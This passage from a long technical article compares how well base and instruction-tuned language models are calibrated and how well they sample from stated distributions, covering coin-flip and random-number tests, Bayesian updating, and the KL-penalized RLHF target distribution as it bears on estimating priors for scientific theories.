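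A remaining difficulty is that a model writes one token at a time. To lower the probability of its Jupiter answers from 0.70 to 0.60, it has to start changing probabilities at the first token, before it has written any answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the change is simple to compute if the model can estimate, at each point, its chance $g$ of ending up in the leading group. In the example, the adjustment multiplies each candidate token's probability by $1-\tfrac{5}{14}g$ and then rescales. The token "Jupiter" makes a Jupiter answer certain ($g=1$), so its factor is 9/14. "Saturn" rules one out ($g=0$), so its factor is 1. "The" is compatible with either answer ($g=0.7$), so its factor is 3/4, and rescaling restores its original probability.

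The model therefore has to foresee which kind of answer it will give, though it doesn't have to know which answer is correct. The researchers have no proof that a model with this foresight will actually learn the adjustment in training. Their overall claim is a conjecture with proofs of some of its steps, and they drew three predictions from it:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly.
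- Models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR need not be, because those methods, unlike SFT, drop the $-\log p$ penalty. The theory does not rule out calibration in these models.
- Calibration may fail when a model reasons its way to an answer that it couldn't have foreseen.

They also tested the foresight condition by training small LoRA add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own final answers from grade-school maths questions alone. Calibration was worst where the add-on predicted poorly. This happened whenever the model reasoned before answering, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. The result fits the theory, but it rests on fifteen measurements from one model family and one dataset.

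### Tests on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for maths only, after writing out their reasoning (a *chain of thought*).

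Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either style. Calibration did not visibly depend on size or accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. In the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were usually better calibrated. The lack of a visible link to size or accuracy limits what the finding means for priors, because a small base model can be calibrated while knowing very little, as Pythia-1.4B was in the test on voice requests.

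The calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on the competition-level problems show how large the differences can be.

| Model and answer style | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, word or number | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Tuned, word or number | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
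| Tuned, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.94 means that a model gave almost the same answer every time and was almost always wrong. The single-word figures probably exaggerate the problem. Qwen models often reasoned even when asked for one word, and the researchers discarded replies whose first line exceeded 15 characters, so the remaining answers may be unrepresentative. They did not filter the sentence answers this way, and the tuned models' errors on those were still at least 16 times those of the base models.

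"Tuned" covers several kinds of training, and the study separates them only in the Mistral comparison, where the SFT version stayed better calibrated than the DPO version, as the theory would suggest. The 2025 preprint attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning", while the abstract of the 2026 conference version attributes it to "instruction-tuning procedures". The Mistral result fits the preprint's narrower wording better.

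However, SFT can make a model overconfident. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues found that this happens when the fine-tuning data agrees with what the model already knows, while new knowledge improves calibration. Much ordinary instruction data is of the first kind, because a capable base model has already learned the facts in it during pretraining.

The study has no matching comparison for RLVR, so the evidence comes from other papers. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that a reward for correct answers alone does not depend on confidence, so a confident mistake earns the same reward as a hesitant one. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), confidence on mathematical problems rose during RLVR and overconfidence got worse.

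### Chain of thought

Reasoning raised the base models' calibration error from about 0.02 to at least 0.20 in the table, as the theory predicted, and made the models underconfident. If 30 of 50 chains of thought on a grade-school problem end in 18 and the other 20 end in a dozen different numbers, the model's confidence in 18 is 0.60. Yet the leading answer on problems like this is almost always right, because correct chains all reach the same answer while arithmetic slips lead to many different wrong ones.

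This kind of error is relatively easy to correct. If answers given with a confidence of 0.60 consistently have an accuracy of 0.97, a researcher with enough questions with known answers can relabel that confidence as 0.97.

Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on the grade-school problems but overconfident on the harder ones. Reasoning still reduced their error. In the three Qwen3 pairs, the tuned models' error fell to between 0.10 and 0.15, lower than the base models' error when they reasoned. The base models' large advantage in this table exists only for direct answers.

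*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar benefit in models that answer questions about images. With reasoning, agreement between sampled answers became better calibrated in all sixteen pairs of model and dataset that allowed a comparison, but token probabilities usually became worse calibrated. For InternVL3-9B, the calibration error of the token probabilities on a set of visual maths problems rose from 0.047 to 0.200. The reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model produces the final token, so the remaining doubt shows up only when the model is sampled repeatedly.

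### Long answers to scientific questions

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this on scientific material. Only one of its two parts includes base models.

The comparison with base models used questions answered with a single letter, ranging from MMLU to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to look up. Tuning usually worsened calibration, as in other multiple-choice tests, and many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter whatever the question. Mistral's models were an exception.

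Müller and colleagues distinguish this collapse from ordinary overconfidence. They argue that rescaling can't recover information the scores no longer contain, so the temperature adjustment that worked for Anthropic's 2022 model would not help. They also warn that ECE can fail to reveal the problem, as it did with Anna's constant forecasts.

The benchmark also covers *reasoning models*, tuned models trained to write long chains of thought. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral tended to commit to one option early, and their letter probabilities collapsed like those of other tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model considered several options before answering and were calibrated about as well as base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the split, but the developers have not disclosed enough for them to check. A reasoning model's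 calibration on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence about the calibration of a model from another company.

The other part of the benchmark used long answers. Müller and colleagues excluded base models, which followed the task too poorly. They collected 685,000 replies from 12 tuned and reasoning models, on questions that ran from simple arithmetic to university-level physics and chemistry. Average reply length ranged from 286 tokens on the simplest arithmetic set to 2,403 on GPQA.

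For the multiple-choice sets, the model was given one option at a time and reasoned about whether it was correct, ten times per option. The confidence score for each reply was the share of the other nine that reached the same verdict. For calculations, the score was based on matching final numbers instead of verdicts.

Agreement between replies was well calibrated across model families and datasets, and none of the other three methods was:

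- Stated probabilities were mostly high and bore no relation to accuracy in the ordinary tuned models. Reasoning models did slightly better, gpt-oss in particular.
- The token probability of "true", read after the model had given its answer, was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right.
- A method that multiplies confidence over all the tokens gave nearly zero for every long answer.

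Müller and colleagues present their result as an extension of the Apple study to harder problems. Both studies support estimating confidence from how often sampled answers share a meaning, rather than from token probabilities. But the Apple team found good calibration in base models that answered directly, and often found poor calibration in tuned models that reasoned. The long-answer test included only tuned models that reasoned, so the two studies' results conflict unless the tasks or measures explain the difference.

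The measures explain some of the difference. The Apple study scores only the leading answer to each question, while the benchmark scores every reply. Suppose eight of ten replies reject an option and two accept it. The eight get a confidence of 7/9 and the two get 1/9. If the option is wrong, the eight confident replies are right and the two unconfident ones are wrong. Müller and colleagues summarize calibration partly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, and scoring every reply raises that correlation. Suppose a model's majority verdict is right 90% of the time whether the majority is six replies or ten. The size of the majority then doesn't help predict whether the verdict is right, yet the correlation would still be about 0.9. The benchmark's calibration plots are better evidence, because they show how often replies at each level of confidence were right.

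Several of the datasets test school-level science, and easy questions also limit how overconfident a model can be. A model that is right 95% of the time can't be overconfident by more than five percentage points on average. GPQA and SciBench, a set of university-level calculations, are harder. The models' answers varied more on both, as they should if variation measures doubt.

In the Apple study, tuned models that reasoned before answering had a moderate calibration error of 0.10 to 0.15 on competition maths, far below the errors of the same models without reasoning. Together, the studies suggest that agreement between independent chains of thought is the best measure of confidence to take from a tuned model. They don't show how a base model would do on long scientific questions.

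### From answer keys to theories

The explanation from Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple applies to questions like those in the pretraining text. They would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, where the usual text is wrong. (Anthropic's largest base models were calibrated on TruthfulQA in 2022, but with the answer options listed.) Nakkiran and colleagues add that a model can be calibrated on trivia and on maths separately, provided it can tell which kind of question it has been given. A model can't tell from a question that the accepted theory will turn out to be false, so calibration over a whole field doesn't carry over to those cases.

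Suppose a base model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the textbook explanation on each of a hundred questions, and ninety of the explanations are right. The model is calibrated over the hundred questions, but it also assigns 0.9 to the ten explanations that are wrong. An expert with the same textbooks might do no better. If a scientist asks only about topics where recent results look odd, the wrong explanations are probably over-represented, and 0.9 is then too high.

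A prior also needs more than a calibrated leading answer, because Bayes' rule uses the probabilities of all the rival theories. Even if 0.70 is the right probability for the leading theory, the model may have divided the other 0.30 badly among the rest. Nakkiran and colleagues think it is too much to expect every group of answers to be right as often as its share suggests, because there are far too many possible adjustments for training to have made them all.

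When a model is asked about one theory at a time, the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", but errors in its confidence can still cancel out between the two. For example, a model might be right 70% of the time when it answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.8, and 90% of the time when it answers "no" with the same confidence. With equal numbers of each answer, it would look perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. But it would still overrate the theories it accepts, which are the ones a researcher would spend money testing.

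Judging a new theory usually also takes reasoning, because one has to work out what the theory predicts and compare that with known results. A base model's quick answer has the better calibration guarantee but skips this reasoning. The guarantee no longer holds once the model reasons, and the best evidence then favors sampling many chains of reasoning from a tuned model. All of that evidence comes from problems with one checkable answer. Sampling works in arithmetic because correct chains reach the same answer while wrong ones reach different answers, but chains about a theory could also agree because they repeat a popular, mistaken argument. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) says of reasoning in general that sampling stops helping when a model produces only slight variations on the same flawed logic. Müller and colleagues also name shared errors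 as a danger, though they saw no systematic sign of them in their tests.

Theories are also harder to group than trivia answers. When Müller and colleagues had three models judge 10,000 replies to MMLU questions, all three agreed on 97.7% of them, but each judgement concerned a single option from a fixed list. Deciding whether "inflammation causes depression" and "immune activation contributes to some cases of depression" are the same theory requires scientific judgement. If 20 of 50 answers give one and 15 give the other, the leading theory's confidence is 0.40 when they count as separate and 0.70 when they count as one. A model could be calibrated under both groupings, because the broader claim is true more often. A researcher therefore has to choose a grouping before comparing priors. The Scientist AI proposal faces the same problem in mapping phrases to scientific states.

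## Coins, dice and random numbers as tests with a known right distribution

A fair coin lands heads half the time, so a model that simulates coin flips should answer "heads" in about half of its replies. No expert can give such an exact figure for a theory of depression. Because every possible answer in a chance task has a known probability, a researcher can measure exactly how much spread a model's answers have lost on a single question. Calibration tests need a large set of claims.

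The usual measure is *total variation distance*. For a model's distribution $P$ and the right distribution $Q$, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Suppose a model answers "heads" 85% of the time for a fair coin. The total variation distance between its answers and the right distribution is $\tfrac12(|0.85-0.5|+|0.15-0.5|)=0.35$, which is the amount of probability that would have to move from heads to tails to correct it. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means the two distributions don't overlap. A model that always says "heads" has a distance of 0.5 for a fair coin but only 0.3 for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, so the same fault produces a smaller distance when the coin favors heads.

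### Early evidence from text-davinci-002

*Mode collapse* is the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few answers when many are possible. OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-002 became a well-known example in 2022. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it usually gave 97 the highest probability, while davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Other wordings could change the tuned model's top answer to 33 or 42, but one number usually still got between 10% and 70% of the probability. The tuned model spread its probability more evenly when the prompt imitated a Python session calling a random-number function, so it could still vary its answers in some contexts.

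OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. It did not use RLHF, which many people had blamed for the model's fixation on 97. The next model, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF and showed no such fixation. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have more spread than the SFT or RLHF version.

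Some researchers concluded that RLHF has no special tendency to cause collapse. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which ordinary SFT lacks. But the penalty only limits the drift, since high-scoring answers still gain probability at the expense of the rest. The evidence was also thin, because it came from a handful of prompts and davinci was probably not the model that OpenAI had tuned to make text-davinci-002.

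Open-weight models have since allowed proper comparisons. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the full distribution over numbers in base and tuned versions of the same models. In all 15 usable pairs, the instruction-tuned model's distribution was less even than the base model's. For numbers between 1 and 100, the most common favorite was 42.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions at picking a random number from 0 to 10. The base model came closest to random, followed by the SFT version and then the others. When the models generated sequences of numbers, the base model's most often contained three repetitions, as truly random sequences did, while the tuned models' most often contained none. At 70 billion parameters, some tuned models used the numbers more evenly than the base model,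 but a model can do this without being random, by avoiding repeats.

### Base and tuned models with a stated target

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on the problem. The researchers asked GPT-4o 200 times, at temperature 1, for a random whole number between 1 and 100. It answered 42 in 78% of its replies, and 85 of the 100 numbers never came up, compared with about 13 expected in 200 fair draws. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of its replies.

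Among later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of its replies. GPT-5.4 did much better. Its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its replies, and it gave 59 different numbers.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 replies. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The model therefore used the percentages only to pick the more likely option.

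Raising the temperature can't correct this. In the 70/30 test, GPT-4o's token probability for A was about 2.5 million times its probability for B. Temperature divides the logarithm of that ratio, so bringing the ratio down to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. By comparison, a temperature of 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration on multiple-choice questions in the RLHF model that Anthropic tested in 2022.

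Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions on five targets to see what tuning contributed. Two targets were even (a fair coin and the numbers 1 to 5 with equal probability), and all three tuned models did worse than their base models on both. The table gives the distances for the three uneven targets and the average over all five.

| Target | Llama 3.1 8B, base / tuned | Mistral 7B, base / tuned | Qwen2.5 7B, base / tuned |
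|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, 70/30 | 0.15 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.30 | 0.08 / 0.30 |
| Five options, 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.37 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.60 |
| Five options, 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 0.50 |
| Average of all five targets | 0.19 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.54 |

The tuned Qwen model's distances equal those of a model that gives one of the most likely answers every time. Mistral's developer describes its tuning as SFT without RLHF, so this kind of collapse doesn't require RLHF, as results from text-davinci-002 had already suggested.

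The base models also sampled poorly. All three missed both five-option targets by at least 0.30, and Jang and colleagues count anything above 0.20 as a failure. A model that ignored the instructions and spread its answers evenly would score 0.30 on the last target, so no base model did better than that. The same model would score perfectly on the two even targets, so part of the base models' advantage may come from spreading their answers more widely in general rather than from following the requested distribution. On the 70/30 target, Llama's tuned version was almost perfect and clearly better than its base model.

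The prompts differed too. The base models saw three example questions with answers, while the tuned models got the bare request in a chat template. Jang and colleagues removed this difference in an experiment that changed only the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to get the tuning update $\tau$, then added a fraction $\alpha$ of it back to the base model:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\tau$$

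Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model, $\alpha=1$ gives the tuned model, and $\alpha=1.25$ takes the tuning further than the developer did. Every version got the base model's prompt.

| Average distance at $\alpha$ = | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to fully tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

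With the same prompt as the base model, the tuned Qwen model scored 0.459, and with its chat template it scored 0.540. About a quarter of the original gap between base and tuned Qwen therefore came from the prompt, and the rest from the weights.

More training doesn't necessarily cause this loss. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and continued pretraining on trillions of tokens of non-instruction data. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

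The Allen Institute for AI releases a checkpoint of OLMo-2 after each stage of post-training, so Jang and colleagues could measure how much worse the model got at each stage. The average distance from the right distribution was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO increased the distance by about the same amount, and RLVR increased it by less. But each stage started from the output of the one before, so these figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do if applied directly to a base model.

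### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

GPT-4o could describe the five target distributions but could not sample from them. Its average distance from the targets was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call, and 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities or a list of 20 answers in the right proportions.

Seven attempts to improve the one-answer method barely helped, with average distances between 0.43 and 0.52. One of them asked the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1, as a computer program would, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. But the numbers GPT-4o picked all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time.

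In a list of coin flips, the model alternated between heads and tails and wrote nearly the same sequence each time, so the lists were not sets of random draws either. The model was producing a pattern with the right proportions, which would also explain why the tuned models that West and Potts tested repeated numbers too rarely. A list of one item matched the right distribution as poorly as an ordinary answer did.

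Llama's base model could also describe the targets. Its lists were 0.01 to 0.17 away from the five targets, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for the tuned version. Tuning had therefore made the model worse at sampling but as good or slightly better at description.

This split may be a reasonable result of training an assistant. If a user asks whether a claim is true and the evidence favors it at 80%, a helpful assistant should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" to four users and "no" to the fifth. Developers have little reason to reward random answers, but anyone who estimates a prior by counting a tuned model's repeated answers is relying on that randomness.

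The coin tests make describing a distribution look easier than it is, because the prompt contains the right probabilities and the model only has to repeat them. Jang and colleagues ran a harder test, using 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans to compare two ways of predicting the answers. In one, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 imaginary people with different ages, incomes and politics. In the other, it estimated the share of the public that would choose each answer.

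The model's estimates were on average 0.22 from the real results, while the imaginary people's answers were 0.46 away. Even on the 25 questions where the estimates were worst, they were closer than the imaginary people's answers, at 0.34 against 0.49. When the researchers asked an imaginary person the same question 50 times, the answer never changed in 57% of cases.

The survey results favor asking for a probability, but they don't show that the probability a model states for a theory will be reliable. The text that models learn from often discusses Americans' opinions. On MMLU, where models had to judge individual answers, their stated percentages were much worse calibrated than their token probabilities. A model may be able to report how opinion is divided even if it can't judge how likely a particular claim is to be true.

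The coin results also don't contradict the good calibration that Müller and colleagues found when tuned models reasoned repeatedly about scientific questions. Different lines of reasoning can lead to different answers to a physics problem, and the disagreement can reflect how hard the problem is. A coin flip gives the model nothing to reason about, so any variation in its answers has to come directly from the probabilities it assigns to them.

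### Which stage removes the variety

Longer answers don't always lose variety at the same stage of post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to story writing. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Their table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

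| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three stages with different data. Think, whose SFT data was reasoning written by only two other models, lost most of its variety at that stage. Instruct, whose data came from more sources, lost less during SFT but more during DPO. Both ended up with about a third of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when variety is lost more than how much is lost in the end.

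The comparison is imperfect because the developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after its SFT, so Instruct regained some variety that Think had lost. Still, the result could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether SFT or DPO damages calibration. Zhu and colleagues also found that SFT did more harm with the more uniform of two datasets.

The RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept nearly all of their variety. They may have kept more variety partly because they learned less, as they scored between 50% and 61% on grade-school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

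Losing variety isn't always harmful, because some of the lost answers are wrong. On six tasks, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety remained among correct answers. Excluding wrong answers left less than 10% of the loss on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. On TruthfulQA, taking the majority answer among 16 made every model less accurate than taking its single most likely answer, because the 16 answers agreed on the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

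### Learning from coin flips

A prior also has to change when evidence arrives. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring the probability that models gave to the token "heads" after prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model tested began with a bias towards heads.

The base models generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever bias the prompt stated for the coin. The tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%. In a similar experiment with dice, however, the base models usually did better than the tuned ones.

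Showing the models actual flips corrected their probabilities more than telling them the coin's bias. Three flips brought the probabilities much closer to the right ones, but even a hundred did not remove all the error. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a roughly Bayesian way and that most of the remaining error comes from bad priors.

The details of the updating are less reassuring. A Bayesian can keep two tallies, $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails, whose starting values express the prior. After each flip, one adds 1 to the matching tally, and the estimated chance of heads is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. To match the models' behavior, Gupta and colleagues had to shrink both tallies by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip:

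$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+I(\text{heads}),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+I(\text{tails})$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the flip had that result and 0 otherwise. Ordinary Bayesian updating uses $\gamma=1$. With a smaller $\gamma$, older flips count less, and all the flips together never count for more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ flips at full weight.

| Model | $\gamma$, base | Flips remembered | $\gamma$, tuned | Flips remembered |
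|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

A memory of two flips is very short, although the paper describes the discounting as slight. If the tuned Llama model put the chance of heads at 0.75, a single tails would lower its estimate to 0.35. A Bayesian with the same estimate after 50 flips would lower it only to about 0.74. Some forgetting was sensible in this experiment, because the coin changed halfway through from 75% heads to 25%. Tuning shortened the memory in two of the three model pairs and lengthened it in the Mistral pair, so the results are too mixed to support a general rule.

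*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a different error in larger models. It showed seven tuned models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, a hundred coin flips each and asked for a prediction of the next one. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the right estimate of the probability of heads after $t$ flips with $n$ heads is $(1+n)/(2+t)$, which is 0.73 after 15 heads in 20 flips. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues call the good updating in the earlier study "highly circumstantial".

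The wording may explain part of the overshoot. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction for every flip is heads. A model trained to give the best answer could therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads", even if it had estimated the coin's bias correctly. Samanta and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether tuning caused the overconfidence.

They found a related problem when models had to infer a film viewer's tastes and predict a rating. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 32B model was closer than the 3B model to the right probabilities for the type of viewer (a distance of 0.47, down from 0.61) but further from the right probabilities for the rating (0.66, up from 0.37). The right probabilities came from a Bayesian calculation that had more detailed information about the viewers than the models did, so some error was unavoidable, but this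 doesn't explain why the rating predictions got worse with size.

### When there is little evidence

After seeing a hundred coin flips, a model can correct much of the error in a bad prior. A scientist choosing a first experiment has no data yet, and may get only one or two results before the money runs out. The conclusion then depends largely on the starting probabilities, and a prior with too little spread does more harm than one with too much.

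Suppose the right prior is 0.7 for one theory and 0.3 for its rival, and an experiment gives a result ten times as likely under the rival. The rival's probability should rise to 0.81. A researcher who started from an even split would get 0.91, which is too high but still correctly favors the rival. A researcher who estimated the prior by counting 200 answers from a collapsed model, all naming the first theory, would give the rival a prior of zero, and its probability would remain zero after the experiment.

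Spreading probability too evenly is a bigger problem when there are many theories, because an even prior doesn't rank them. The base models' failures on the uneven targets therefore matter, even though their distributions stayed more spread out than those of the tuned models.

A researcher can avoid some of these errors by asking a model for probabilities before showing it the evidence, then applying Bayes' rule separately. The model's short memory and overshooting would no longer affect the calculation, but any error in the starting probabilities would remain. Chance tasks can rule out a method that fails to reproduce a 70/30 split stated in the prompt, but they can't show how large the error is for a scientific theory, because nobody knows the right probabilities for an open scientific question.

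## How reward training reshapes probabilities, and attempts to undo it

Tuned models put too much probability on a few answers, and for RLHF a short formula explains much of the effect. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives this formula, which gives the distribution RLHF would produce if training worked perfectly. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with a term for human approval in place of the likelihood of the evidence. The formula also helps explain why raising the temperature corrects the probabilities of some tuned models but not others.

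### The distribution that reward training aims at

If training only raises the average reward, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse onto one answer would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability left on the second-best answer would lower the average.

RLHF therefore normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer and $\pi(x)$ the probability after training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

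$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Training then maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the penalty, where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Putting both terms under one sum gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

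The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z=\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training can't change the first term, and the second is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The target of RLHF is therefore the distribution obtained by multiplying each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. DPO has the same target.

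Real training only approximates $\pi^*$, partly because a network may be unable to represent it exactly. The starting model has usually already had SFT, in which case the formula describes only what happens after SFT.

### Approval in place of evidence

Suppose a model gives theories A, B and C of a disease probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raters like answers that name A, so the reward is 1 for A and 0 for the others. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the multiplier for A is $e^{2}\approx 7.39$.

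| | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After multiplying by $e^{r/\beta}$ | 3.69 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After rescaling | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After a temperature of 4.9 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

An experiment whose result was 7.39 times as likely under A as under B or C would have changed the probabilities in the same way. Korbak and colleagues formalize this parallel by treating "this answer is optimal" as an event that has probability $e^{r(x)}$ for answer $x$, with rewards of zero or less. Applying Bayes' rule to that event gives $\pi^*$ with $\beta=1$. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and the posterior is the model's distribution over texts given that they are inoffensive.

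In the disease example, the "evidence" is that a rater would approve of the answer. If raters approve of theory A because they have heard of it, its probability rises as much as if a clinical trial had supported it. A researcher who uses 0.88 as a prior and then adds the trial results is starting from a probability that has already been updated on the raters' preferences.

Expert raters' approval would at least be related to the truth, but the size of the update would still depend on $\beta$. Standard reward-model training sets the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, training aims to multiply A's odds against B by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which is the same mistake as counting one weak experiment ten times.

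*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* describes the result of reward training as *preference collapse*, in which the tuned model favors the preferred answer more strongly than people do. It argues that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

Raising the temperature can't undo the change in the example. Tuning raised the ratio of A to B from 1.67 to 12.3 but left the ratio of B to C at 1.5. A temperature of about 4.9 returns A and B to their original ratio, but it also shrinks the ratio of B to C to 1.09, which makes those two look almost equally probable. To undo the change fully, the researcher would have to divide each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which requires either the reward for every theory or the starting model. Anyone who has the starting model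 can read the original probabilities directly.

A finite reward never reduces a probability to zero, so in principle the rival theories still have some token probability, but they may not appear in samples. With $\beta=0.1$ and the original rewards, B and C would have a combined probability of about 1 in 22,000.

### A preference for typical text

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of mode collapse to a *typicality bias*: people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, even among answers of equal quality. They model this as a part of the reward that rises with the log of the starting probability. If that is the whole reward, so that $r(x)=\alpha\log\pi_0(x)$, the formula becomes

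$$\pi^*(x)\propto \pi_0(x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Every probability is raised to the same power. When $\alpha=\beta$, the power is 2, and the probabilities of the three theories change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each and restores the original values exactly.

A real reward probably mixes the two effects. If raters like both typical text and theory A, then with the same numbers as before, a temperature of 2 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. The ratio of B to C is right again, but A is still too probable.

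This would explain why adjusting the temperature works better for some models than others. The RLHF model that Anthropic tested in 2022 behaved as if training had mainly raised its probabilities to a power. A fitted temperature only partly corrected the DPO model, which looks more like a mixture. Neither study measured the rewards, though, so other explanations are possible.

Typicality bias lowers the probability of unpopular theories the most. If the textbook explanation is initially 50 times as probable as an unfashionable rival, squaring the probabilities makes it 2,500 times as probable. The rival would then need about six extra observations, each favoring it two to one, to return to its original odds.

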